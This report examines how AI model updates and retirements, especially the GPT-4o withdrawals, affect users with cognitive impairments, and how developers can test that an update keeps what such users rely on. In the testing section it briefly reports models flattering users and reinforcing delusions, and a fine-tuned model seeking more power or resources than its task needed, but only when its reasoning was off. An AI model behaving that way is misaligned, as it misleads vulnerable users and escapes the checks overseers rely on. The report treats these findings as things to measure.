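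Maria differs from the NeuroPage participants in two ways. First, she would still have an assistant after an update, and it might help her with many things as well as before. Second, a person reminded to take pills at nine every day can eventually do it unprompted, but Maria's worries change from one morning to the next. She might learn to open her mail every day without being told, but the assistant would still have to work out what to do about each letter. People like her may therefore keep less of the benefit than the participants with traumatic injuries did.

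### How far does this apply to language models?

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that language models accept ordinary speech. A person whose symbols have moved has to relearn where they are, but Maria can say "just tell me the first thing" to any model. If she can't, her sister could save the instruction once and the developer could carry it over to each new model. An assistant's wording also varies from day to day, even when its model stays the same, so Maria has never practiced with anything as fixed as a symbol grid, and her habit may be more flexible.

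A case from paralysis research suggests that developers could preserve a routine while replacing nearly everything behind it. A completely paralyzed man spelled words with a system that read out groups of letters, each named after a color (A to F were "yellow"). When researchers replaced his external equipment with a brain implant, they kept the groups and the colors. *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* suggests that keeping them probably helped him retain the scheme. He is one patient, and his long-term memory was well preserved, so he might have managed with a new scheme too. But the principle would suit an AI assistant, whose developer could change the weights and still have it give Maria one step at a time.

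Saved instructions can do this only for behavior that someone has identified. Maria's sister might think to ask for short answers. She is less likely to ask the assistant to answer a repeated question as if for the first time, because she may not know that it does so. Two models can also respond differently to the same instruction. Told "One step at a time," one model might give a single action and another a paragraph containing three.

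Changes to a model are also harder to see than changes to a screen. If the microphone button moves, Maria's sister can notice within seconds and show her where it went. If the new model sounds impatient only on the third repetition, her sister could try it for ten minutes and find nothing wrong. Maria might run into the problem only on a bad morning, when she is least able to explain it.

Whether the better model leaves her worse off depends largely on how long she takes to adjust. Suppose, using round numbers from the pager trial, that she completes 72% of her tasks with the old model and would complete 47% without a working routine. The new model would raise this to 77% once she has learned to use it. If learning takes seven weeks and she gets no benefit until then, she would fall 25 percentage points behind in each of those weeks, then gain back five points a week and break even 42 weeks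 after the change. GPT-5.6 will have been public for less than 24 weeks when it leaves ChatGPT, so she would still be behind when the next change arrived. If she adjusted in one week, she would break even after six, and the update would be good for her.

These numbers are only illustrative, and researchers have not measured the most important one, the time a user takes to adjust. No one appears to have recorded which tasks people with memory impairments could do before and after a change of model. There also seem to be no controlled studies of ordinary software updates among people with dementia or brain injury. Users have described their experiences after past model changes, and engineers can measure whether an update breaks things that used to work, but neither shows how long Maria would need to adjust.

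A developer could test this with the design of the NeuroPage trial. The developer would ask volunteers with cognitive impairments to choose the tasks that matter to them, then move half the volunteers to the new model and let the other half keep the old one for seven more weeks. It would have to keep the old model running during the trial and offer it again to anyone who was struggling.

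## How can a developer test whether an update keeps what a user relies on?

A developer can give the old and new models the same tasks and count the ones that only the old model gets right. An average score hides these regressions because new successes cancel them out. To protect a user like Maria, the tasks have to resemble her routines, and many such tasks have no single right answer. Comparing replies, however carefully, can't show whether she can still complete her morning routine, so people with cognitive impairments have to take part in some of the testing.

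### What an average score hides

Developers usually compare models by their average scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Meta's Llama model the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. The newer version's average score was 1.6 points higher. It was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions but reliably worse on 10.3%, more than chance alone would explain. It improved in law, economics and psychology and got worse in physics. An update to another model, Qwen, raised the average by 2.8 points, and its losses were no greater than chance could produce. So updates don't always cause regressions on this scale, but a developer can't tell from the average whether one has.

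Two measures show such losses. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the compatibility score, which is the share of tasks the old model got right that the new model also gets right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the negative flip rate for image classifiers, which is the share of all tasks that go from right to wrong.

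Suppose a developer tests 100 of Maria's routine tasks. The old model succeeds on 80 and the new one on 90, but 8 of the original 80 now fail.

| | New model succeeds | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model fails | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy rises by 10 points, because 18 tasks improve and 8 get worse. The compatibility score is 72/80, or 0.90, and the negative flip rate is 8/100, or 8%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides by the number of tasks the old model got right, which would make Maria's negative flip rate 8/80, or 10%. A developer that publishes a rate should say which definition it used.

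The developer can't tell from the two averages how many tasks regressed, because success rates of 80% and 90% are consistent with anywhere from zero to ten regressions. If eight tasks regressed and Maria does five of the original 80 each morning, picked at random, at least one will fail on about 42% of mornings.

Neither measure accounts for how much a task matters. If one of the eight is checking whether she has already taken her pills, 18 new successes may not make up for it. A developer could list a few tasks that must not fail, whatever the overall score.

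### When a more accurate AI leads to worse decisions

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether people can do worse with a more accurate AI. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labeled objects as defective or not. Workers who accepted a label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead have the correct answer computed, for no gain or loss. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as mislabeling blue squares. Workers who always accepted its labels would break even on average, so they could make money only by learning when to trust it.

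After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, the remaining errors all fell within the old pattern (for example, only small blue squares), and the workers did better than before. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before the update. Those workers did worse than they would have without the update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

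The payments partly explain this result. A worker who knew the pattern perfectly could earn an average of 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. The better AI was therefore worth at most 0.2 cents a round, while accepting a wrong label cost 16 cents. If mistakes had cost less, the update might have been worthwhile. Some of Maria's mistakes would be serious, such as taking her pills twice. The workers also saw the result of every decision at once, whereas Maria might find out weeks later that she never answered the bank.

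Ordinary retraining does little to prevent such losses. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The retrained versions performed better, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

The researchers then changed the quantity that training minimizes from L, the usual penalty for errors, to L + λD. D is an extra penalty for errors on examples the old model got right, and λ sets how much it counts. A moderate λ made the new classifier more compatible and reduced its performance only slightly, while very high compatibility reduced performance more.

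An update can be safe for Maria without preserving everything. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it keeps the right answers that a particular user trusts the AI to give. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the training penalty to individual users, and the results varied widely from user to user.

### Applying the method to language models

*MUSCLE* (2024) brought this kind of training to language models. It trains a compatibility adapter, a small add-on to the new model, to preserve what the old model got right. According to Cacioli, the adapter reduced negative flips by up to 40%.

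*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) measures how far the effects of an update spread. Usama and Qadir trained models to change their answers in one declared area, such as medicine, and then looked for changes everywhere else. For typical updates, only about 7% to 36% of the changed answers were in the intended area. One medical update raised accuracy in other areas by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the answers there switched between right and wrong. An update meant to improve an assistant's medical answers could plausibly also change how it handles Maria's mail.

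Usama and Qadir's remedy, anchoring, trains the new model to repeat the old model's decisions on a set of sample prompts. In one case it cut unintended changes from 21.8% of answers to 1.6% and kept the intended change. Anchoring worked well only when the sample prompts had the same format as the prompts it was meant to protect. A developer would therefore need examples of conversations like Maria's to protect them, and should collect those examples only with users' consent.

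An update can test well overall and still seriously harm a small group of users. One anchored update changed 5.3% of answers outside its intended area but rewrote about 90% of the answers to one group of closely related questions. Changes could similarly be concentrated among users with cognitive impairments, so a developer should report results for these users separately.

These methods work best when an answer is a clear decision, such as a letter in a multiple-choice test. In open-ended chat, even an unchanged model's replies vary. When Usama and Qadir reran the same models, changing only how requests were grouped for processing, the substance of 11% to 21% of the replies changed. A developer therefore needs to measure how much the old model's replies vary between runs before comparing them with the new model's.

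Human reviewers can save time by checking only the cases where the old and updated models disagree. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method that approved 56% of harmless updates this way without any human labels. But in chat the wording nearly always differs, so the developer would first have to reduce each reply to the feature that matters, such as how many actions Maria must take to follow it.

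A developer could also keep the old model for the riskiest requests. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs that an answer would regress and found none that worked across all tasks and updates. When they sent the riskiest 10% of prompts back to the old model, they found a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, in only one of three examples. Switching between models could also change the assistant's manner halfway through Maria's morning.

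Developers should test the whole assistant, since a model may behave differently there than through the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in ChatGPT. They also found that one API model's behavior reversed within two months, although its name stayed the same.

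A small firm that builds an app on someone else's model can run its own checks. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a new model until it passes the firm's tests. Gates can't stop a change that the provider makes without notice, but the firm can detect one cheaply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that costs about 14 cents a year for hourly checks. The paper reports on 189 API endpoints monitored for over four months and concludes that undisclosed changes were pervasive. The method can detect that a model has changed, but not how the change will affect Maria.

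### Scoring behavior that has no single right answer

Much of what Maria relies on is a manner of replying, which a developer can still turn into tests with visible results.

| What Maria relies on | Test | Sign that the update kept it |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | Mention the letter from the bank | The reply gives one action and ends |
| Patience with repetition | Ask the same question three times in ten minutes | The third answer is as plain as the first and doesn't mention the earlier ones |
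| Help when she is confused | Say "I don't know what I was doing" halfway through a task | The reply restates the current step and adds nothing new |
| Tone | Show reviewers old and new replies without saying which is which | They don't find the new ones more impatient |

A program could count the actions in a reply. But patience and help with confusion show only over several turns, so a benchmark of single questions would miss them.

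One way researchers measure a model's persona is to ask it the same questions repeatedly. *ContextEcho* (2026) asked 23 models the same 25 questions at 12 points in a long coding session and found that drift was common but varied greatly between models.

A developer can also compare replies in pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) gives a grader model two replies to the same prompt and asks which is, for example, more verbose or more polite. Scores for each trait run from -1 to 1, with zero meaning no difference. The paper compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from about the same time, one released to the public and the other entered in a public ranking. The ranked version scored 0.97 for verbosity relative to the released one. The paper also found that the personality of ChatGPT's models was less stable over time than Claude's or Gemini's.

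Their results suggest that ordinary user feedback may be a poor guide to what Maria needs. They analyzed 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Voters tended to favor longer replies with more formatting and to reject concise ones. The tendency was weak, but a developer that trained a model on such votes could move it away from giving short, single steps.

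Developers can also measure a model's persona from its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used this method on three models and found that all of them drifted from their usual persona in therapy-like conversations. Maria's dictated worries are probably closer to those conversations than to a coding session. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on closed models.

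A developer also has to test every setting a user might get. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, then tested whether it would take more power or resources than a task needed. With step-by-step reasoning on, it did about as well as a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower. An assistant that reasons about some requests and answers others without reasoning could pass a test in one setting and fail in the other.

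### The limits of automated graders

Most of these methods use a language model to grade replies, because people can't read thousands of them for every update. Such graders can be very consistent. Kaplan's gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same 600 replies twice. If a grader is always slightly too harsh, the bias largely cancels out when it scores both the old and the new model. But a grader that can't recognize impatience will miss it in both models.

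The developer has to use the same grader for the old and new models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined language models that judge search results. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgments wrong that Llama 3 had gotten right. If a developer updated its assistant and its grader together, it couldn't tell which update had changed the scores.

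Graders may also misread people with impairments. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), language models assessed how people described a picture. The models were too harsh on informal language and on descriptions that didn't mention anyone's thoughts or feelings, and sometimes too lenient about problems with cause and time. They were grading people's speech, not an assistant's replies, but a grader that misunderstands what Maria said can't reliably judge whether the reply helped her.

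Developers can write criteria better suited to cognitively impaired users. *DEMENTIA-PLAN* (2025) scores replies to people with dementia on qualities such as coherence, memory support and emotional safety, which includes reassuring a confused person without dismissing their experience. It uses human caregivers' replies as the standard, but a language model assigns the scores.

Human graders are also an imperfect standard. The two research assistants in Kirgis and colleagues' study agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41, and each agreed more with the AI grader than with the other assistant. Several people should therefore rate any reply whose tone matters.

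### How many tests are enough?

If a model passes every test, the rule of three gives a limit on how often it might still fail. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explain the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If there are no failures in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate is about 3/n. Passing all 300 of 300 tests supports a failure rate below about 1%, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would do so only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

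Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on the task. If Maria makes 20 requests a day, that rate means an average of one failure every five days. That may be acceptable for recipes but not for questions about her pills. To support a rate below 0.1%, the developer would need 3,000 tests without a failure.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule assumes independent tests with the same chance of failure in each. Asking about the same letter 300 times doesn't count as 300 independent tests of how the model handles mail. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question but counted them as one, because the answers tend to be similar. Even with 30 such questions, the smallest shift Kaplan could reliably detect in how often a model sought more power or resources was about 3 to 11 percentage points. Halving that would take four times as many questions.

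Repeating a test is still useful, because a model may pass once and fail the next time. Cacioli compared single runs with ten runs per question. The single runs missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were noise. Three runs per question were enough for fairly reliable results. A developer should therefore test many different situations and run each one several times.

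The 100 tasks in Maria's example are too few for a precise estimate. If they are a random sample of her routine, the 8 failures among 80 tasks are consistent with a true loss of about 5% to 19% of what the old model did for her.

### A test panel that includes cognitively impaired users

Simulated users can help a developer find obvious problems quickly. *DemMA* (2026) simulates conversations with people who have dementia. Language models, clinicians and medical students judged its realism, but people with dementia did not. Such a simulation can repeat a question hundreds of times overnight, but it can't show what a real person would do after hearing the answer.

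No AI developer appears to have published results from a standing panel of cognitively impaired people who test model updates. A useful panel would include people with different conditions and degrees of impairment, both those who use the assistant alone and those who have help. The developer would pay them and explain the test in a form they can understand.

Panel members would first supply the tasks. Maria and her sister could record a week of her mornings, including the bad ones, and the developer could turn the recordings into tests. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh set. The permanent set would let the developer compare updates, and the fresh set would reflect changes in people's routines.

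The developer would then run the trial suggested earlier, modeled on NeuroPage, to see which tasks members completed with each model. Asking for their opinions would not be enough. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), many people, but not all, noticed when an assistant's personality changed. People may also notice a change and describe it wrongly. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users felt GPT-4o was more empathetic than later models, but measured empathy was the same and the balance between caution and engagement had changed. If Maria said the new model was cold, a developer might make it warmer when her real problem was that it gave her four steps at once.

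A panel would be too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of 40 members became unable to complete an important task, up to about 7% of similar users still could, by the rule of three. Developers therefore need the panel, the larger automated tests, and a way for users to report problems after release.

The panel's main advantage is that it measures whether people finish their tasks. A benchmark can confirm that the new model tells Maria to find the letter and then stops, but not that she finds it and comes back for the next step. She may depend on a pause or a phrase that nobody thought to test. If the new model passes every test but a panel member can no longer finish a task, the developer can compare the old and new conversations to look for what is missing, then add it to the tests for the next update.

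## What happened when models and personas people relied on were changed?

Several times since 2023, companies have changed or withdrawn chatbots that people relied on, and users have protested. OpenAI gave in to protests twice in 2025, over GPT-4o and over ChatGPT's Standard voice, but has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT and set a date for withdrawing the voice. Researchers have studied the protests mainly by sorting posts into categories. This work shows much about users' grief but little about whether they stopped doing everyday tasks such as opening their mail. One survey that covered disability found many reports of harm, but members of the protest campaign ran it and recruited respondents through the campaign's own channels.

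### Replika and Soulmate

Two earlier cases involved companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. In 2023, the company behind Replika removed the app's erotic role-play features. Lai describes a case study in which Ciriello and colleagues (2024) found that users took the change as the death of their companion and felt grief and betrayal, even though the app still worked.

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down. Banks (2024), whose study Lai also summarizes, found that users described the loss of their companions as a deletion, a departure or a death. Users who thought of their companion as portable tried to recreate it on another service, while those who saw it as part of the app mourned it.

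A person who wants to recreate a companion elsewhere presumably has to know what made it distinctive and describe that to a new system. Maria would find this as hard as rewriting a prompt she never wrote. We can learn little else about her from the two cases, because both studies were about relationships, not everyday tasks.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. By Wu's count, no later default had lasted as long by August 2026. A person with memory loss therefore had more than a year to build a routine around it, although its behavior changed during that time. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model too flattering.

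On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. In the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested within hours, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move "key use cases, like creative ideation", and that they preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth, but it did not mention disability.

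GPT-4o was available again, but users who selected it did not always get its responses. On September 27, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might "switch mid-chat" to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models had the improvements users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

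Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If only subscribers could select GPT-4o, its share among people who could choose it was higher. The figure also excludes anyone who had already given up on the model because of routing. It does show that most people had moved on, but the share would also be small if the remaining users had unusual needs.

According to OpenAI's help page, business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular purpose. That was seven weeks longer than Maria would have had with an ordinary subscription.

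Maria might also have had to adjust twice. In its January notice, OpenAI presented GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as models shaped by user feedback, with new controls for warmth and tone. But OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11. If Maria had switched to it the day she lost GPT-4o, she would have had only 26 days to get used to it.

OpenAI has given very different amounts of notice in ChatGPT. The Decoder (2026) reported the periods for GPT-4.5 and o3, two other older models.

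| What OpenAI withdrew | End of access in ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first time | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, second time | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |
| Standard and Advanced voice | December 11, 2026 | 31 days |
| GPT-5.6 | December 23, 2026 | About 30 days |

GPT-4o had the best-known group of dependent users, and they got the shortest notice. A person with memory loss can't easily prepare for a change that has no date, so it would not be enough for OpenAI to reply that these users had known since August 2025 that it wanted to retire the model.

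### The withdrawals announced in November 2026

After OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6, Qué! reported that users were protesting on X about losing their favorite model, and the headline of Blake's article quotes them as saying "this is painful". These protests make it harder to dismiss the one over GPT-4o as a reaction to an unusual model's warmth. Neither article shows how many people objected or whether any of them had an impairment.

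The models' names may hide the change from some users. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the most powerful of the three versions of GPT-5.6 was called Sol. The new default is GPT-6.2 Sol. If Maria or her sister remembers only that the assistant is called Sol, she may not realize that a different model is answering.

OpenAI is withdrawing Standard voice, which transcribes what the user says, has a text model write a reply, and reads the reply aloud in a fairly neutral voice. OpenAI first planned to end it on September 9, 2025. TechRadar's *ChatGPT users complain about losing Standard voice mode* reported at the time that many users objected because they preferred its sound and approach. OpenAI dropped the plan on September 10, according to InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026), and Turley said the company wanted to handle the transition properly. Fourteen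 months later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw both Standard voice and Advanced voice.

TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describes the people objecting this time as a small but vocal part of ChatGPT's users. A petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks OpenAI to offer Standard voice alongside the new one. It lists accessibility among the purposes customers depend on Standard voice for, but its wording can't show how many signers have accessibility needs.

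Advanced voice won't disappear completely on December 11. McNeal reports that OpenAI will keep using it for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live can do both. InternetUA adds that some corporate customers, including those bound by a U.S. government security standard, will switch later. OpenAI can therefore delay a withdrawal for particular uses and customers, but it has not announced a similar delay for people who need the old voice because of a disability.

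### What the protest posts show

Three researchers sorted posts about GPT-4o by what the writers said they had lost. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) covered Japanese and English posts from the first 48 hours. Lai covered nine days of English posts. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages over eight months, of which 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping the model.

| Study | Posts analyzed | Practical reliance | Attachment |
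|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150 | 5% | 58% |
| Lai | 1,482 | 13% | 27% |
| Wu | 22,879 with a stated reason | 11% | 37% |

The categories differ from study to study. Naito's practical category covered usage habits and effects on life, Lai's covered dependence on the model as part of a person's work, and Wu's covered personalized support and a history of working together. In all three, attachment was at least twice as common as practical reliance.

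Practical reliance may have been a bigger issue than these figures suggest, because some of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. Naito put each post in a single category and resolved unclear cases in favor of the stronger emotion. A post from someone who missed the model and could no longer manage her mail would probably count only as attachment. Wu allowed two reasons per post, and 63% of the posts that mentioned personalized support also mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship.

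Lai found that people who relied on the model for practical tasks had learned its quirks and built their own processes around its responses, which could take a lot of work. One creative professional called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". This user could explain what had gone wrong, but Maria might not be able to.

Some people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to losing the model. In Lai's sample, 52% of posts that used words such as "forced" also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such words, so the 52% figure is imprecise. The pattern suggests that keeping both models available for a period would have addressed part of the complaint.

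Few people wrote about moving elsewhere. Alternatives were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify, although 28% of those that gave a reason said nothing else was equivalent. Lai also found few accounts of switching. Many users felt the persona could not exist apart from the model. One wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Wu also categorized what users asked for and concluded that they had specific expectations about how OpenAI should manage a model from release to retirement. Wu thinks a technically successful new version may still fail to replace the old one for its users. This fits the earlier account of regressions, but the posts are weak evidence for it because they record what people believed about the new model, not how well they did with it.

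Wu's percentages are also less certain than the sample size suggests. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to code the posts and describes the reliability results as preliminary. The 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, about ten each. All of them carried the hashtag #keep4o, which people content with the new model had little reason to use.

None of the three studies counted disabled users. Wu's scheme grouped accessibility with equality, rights and human–AI relationships in a broad category called "public value and social ethics". A quarter of the posts that gave a reason fell into this category, but the published totals don't include a separate figure for accessibility.

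### A survey of disabled GPT-4o users

*GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. Duchesne and Xu posted a questionnaire under the #keep4o hashtag and in a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and analyzed 645 responses from ten days in December 2025. They prepared the report for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware.

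Both authors belong to the campaign to keep GPT-4o and use the model as an accommodation themselves. They say so on the first pages, publish their questions and code, and invite readers to check for bias. This openness is to their credit, but it can't correct for who chose to answer the survey. Someone who follows a protest hashtag and opens a survey about "GPT-4o accessibility impacts" probably already believes that the model helped and that losing it would hurt.

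Of the 549 respondents who used or had used GPT-4o, 359 reported a disability or other condition, listing 2.9 conditions on average. These included autism and ADHD, but also chronic illness, eating disorders and other conditions that may not affect thinking. "Disabled users" in this survey is therefore a much wider group than people with cognitive impairments.

The survey may also have missed some cognitively impaired users. Duchesne and Xu offered it only in English and removed 12 people who failed an attention check. Such checks are standard and screen out careless answers, but a person with a brain injury could fail one while answering everything else sincerely. Someone like Maria might never have found the survey, or might have lost track halfway through.

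#### How much they relied on the model

Of the 362 respondents with a condition, 236 (65%) said that GPT-4o was a significant or essential accessibility aid. This share can't be generalized to all disabled ChatGPT users, because people the model helped little had less reason to answer. Still, a few hundred people considered themselves heavily dependent on one model for help with a condition.

The answers from 78 autistic users are the closest to this report's subject. Asked what would happen if the model became unavailable, 62% expected to lose essential daily routines and 82% expected more sensory or cognitive overload. When asked how the model eased the strain of social situations, 54% chose its predictable patterns of interaction. They were describing something like the persona Maria relies on, although they were only predicting the effects of losing it.

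Another result about autistic users is much weaker. Duchesne and Xu report that 90% of autistic respondents found the model a "cognitive bridge", meaning a stable pattern that helped them process information. But the only positive answers they could choose were that it helped significantly or that they depended on it, so anyone it helped a little had no accurate option. Duchesne and Xu acknowledge this problem and note that autistic respondents rated the model's help lower on other questions.

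Voice users gave more specific reasons for their reliance. Of 62 people who used voice at least some of the time, 34 (55%) said they needed it for cognitive processing and 45% said its consistent pacing helped them. Personal preference was the most common reason, at 69%. The group was small and answered a year before the 2026 withdrawal, but GPT-Live changes pacing, among other things.

#### Whether anything could replace it

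Of 244 current users with conditions, 90% (about 220) had looked for a substitute that would meet their accessibility needs, trying Gemini, Grok, Claude and newer GPT models. Of those who looked, 94.5% (about 208) found none adequate.

However, only people who were still using GPT-4o were asked this question. People who had found a good substitute were more likely to have left, and so to be missing from the calculation. Among 47 former users who had relied on the model mainly for accessibility, about a third reported having a suitable alternative, roughly six times the share among those who stayed.

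The survey also doesn't show how people tested the alternatives. Someone who tried a new model for an hour and someone who worked with it for two months could give the same answer. A user with memory loss might need weeks to adjust, so an early failure may not be permanent. Even a temporary failure may matter a great deal if the person can't manage in the meantime.

Duchesne and Xu sent a follow-up survey in early February 2026, after the model's retirement was announced but before it took effect. They received 110 responses, half the number they had asked for. All 80 people who answered a question about having tried GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it did not meet their needs. Such complete agreement is more likely among people campaigning to save a model than among disabled users at large. Even if each of them was right, the result can't be used to estimate how often GPT-5.2 would fail to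 meet other people's needs.

#### What routing did

In the survey, 55.1% of current users with a condition said they had lost necessary support at a critical moment because of routing, compared with 35.2% of those without one. The groups had 256 and 165 people, respectively, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The true difference could be between about 10 and 29 percentage points.

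Both groups came through the same protest channels, so anger at OpenAI should have raised both figures. That makes the gap between them more credible than either figure alone. But the gap may have causes other than greater vulnerability. Routing happened most often when people shared personal experiences or asked for support, and users with conditions may have done both more often. Respondents with a condition also had more reason to stress the harm in a survey about accessibility.

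The report labels the question as avoiding GPT-4o during a difficult moment because of concerns about routing, so some people who "lost" support may have stayed away because they expected a switch, not because one occurred. For Maria, the result could be the same either way. If she stops dictating her worries to the assistant because its manner might change, she gets no help with the letter from the bank.

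The 55.1% figure covers everyone with a condition, including those who got little help from the model, but Duchesne and Xu describe this group in their key findings as people with "the highest accessibility benefits".

People who had left ChatGPT reported a similar gap. Among 94 former users with conditions, 91.5% said disruption from routing had harmed their daily functioning, compared with 73.3% of the 30 without conditions. The group of 30 is too small for a precise comparison. Nearly all former users named routing as a reason for leaving, so the sample consists largely of the people routing bothered most.

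#### Ratings from memory

Duchesne and Xu also asked people to rate their functioning and wellbeing from 1 to 10 for three periods: before they used GPT-4o, while they had stable access, and after August 7, 2025. On average, users with conditions reported gaining 4.1 points while they had stable access and losing 4.1 afterward. Users without conditions reported gaining 3.0 points and losing 3.8.

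Respondents made all three ratings in December 2025. Some were recalling how they felt more than a year earlier, and all knew the survey was about the harm of losing the model. People who are angry about losing a model may remember their life before it as worse, and their life with it as better, than it was. People may also start using an assistant when life is going badly and then improve partly for other reasons.

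The third rating is especially hard to interpret because the respondents were current users, who had regained GPT-4o within days of its removal. Yet those without conditions rated their lives lower after August 7 than before they had ever used the model. Routing and fear of another removal may have caused some of the drop, but the ratings are so low that respondents also seem to have been expressing disapproval of OpenAI.

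#### Why the comparison with antidepressants fails

Duchesne and Xu claim that GPT-4o's benefit is comparable to that of antidepressants. They asked 255 users with conditions to rate how much the model assisted them, from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with the improvement each person recalled. The ratings statistically explained 8.4% of the variation in improvement (R² = 0.084).

The paper then cites analyses of trials in which patients on antidepressants did about 0.30 to 0.36 standard deviations better than patients on placebo. It converts this difference, d, into an R² of 0.02 to 0.03. This conversion is correct for two groups of equal size, where R² = d²/(d² + 4). On this basis, GPT-4o appears to do better than the drugs.

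But the survey's R² and the drug trial figure measure different things. In a drug trial, researchers randomly assign people to the drug or a placebo, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the drug. The survey had no such groups. Its R² measures how well people's answers to one question predict their answers to another. If GPT-4o had helped nobody, but its greatest admirers gave high ratings on both questions, the R² would still be above zero.

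R² is the wrong measure of how much the model helped, because it could also miss a real benefit. If users at each of the five levels of assistance had improved by an average of four points, their lives would have become much better. But R² would be zero, because the level of assistance would not predict how much they improved.

Two smaller errors make the claim look stronger. Duchesne and Xu say that accessibility benefits explain 8.4% to 12.1% of the variation, but the higher figure comes from a calculation that also includes hours of use, age, gender and location. One of the two analyses they cite for antidepressants is, judging by its title, about psychotherapy.

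### What this means for cognitively impaired users

These changes almost certainly affected people with cognitive impairments. Some autistic users in the survey expected to lose daily routines, and a group of voice users relied on steady pacing. Their accounts agree with what Ma and colleagues found when they studied posts by autistic users with different questions in mind. Withdrawing GPT-4o probably disrupted important tasks for some of these users.

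It is not known how many people this happened to, or for how long. Duchesne and Xu collected their last responses a week before the final retirement, so even their follow-up records what people expected, not what happened. Some may have adjusted to a newer model by March, while others may have stopped using ChatGPT and lost help with tasks they could not do alone. People in either group could have given the same answers in December.

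The evidence is weakest for people with dementia, amnesia or severe brain injury, who are less likely to follow a hashtag or finish a long questionnaire. Their silence doesn't show whether they were harmed, since nobody knows how many of them used GPT-4o. Both of OpenAI's reversals followed loud complaints, which these users would struggle to make.

### A study that would show more

Researchers would learn much of this from the trial proposed earlier, in which half the volunteers keep the old model for seven more weeks. They would recruit through memory clinics, brain injury services and autism organizations to reach the people the survey missed, and would include people who like the current model and people who don't. They would ask about tasks and grief separately, so that nobody has to fit into a single category.

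If the developer won't choose at random who keeps the old model, withdrawing it in stages could still allow a comparison between users who have lost it and users who still have it. Business and education customers kept GPT-4o for seven weeks longer than ordinary subscribers, but the two groups differed in many other ways.

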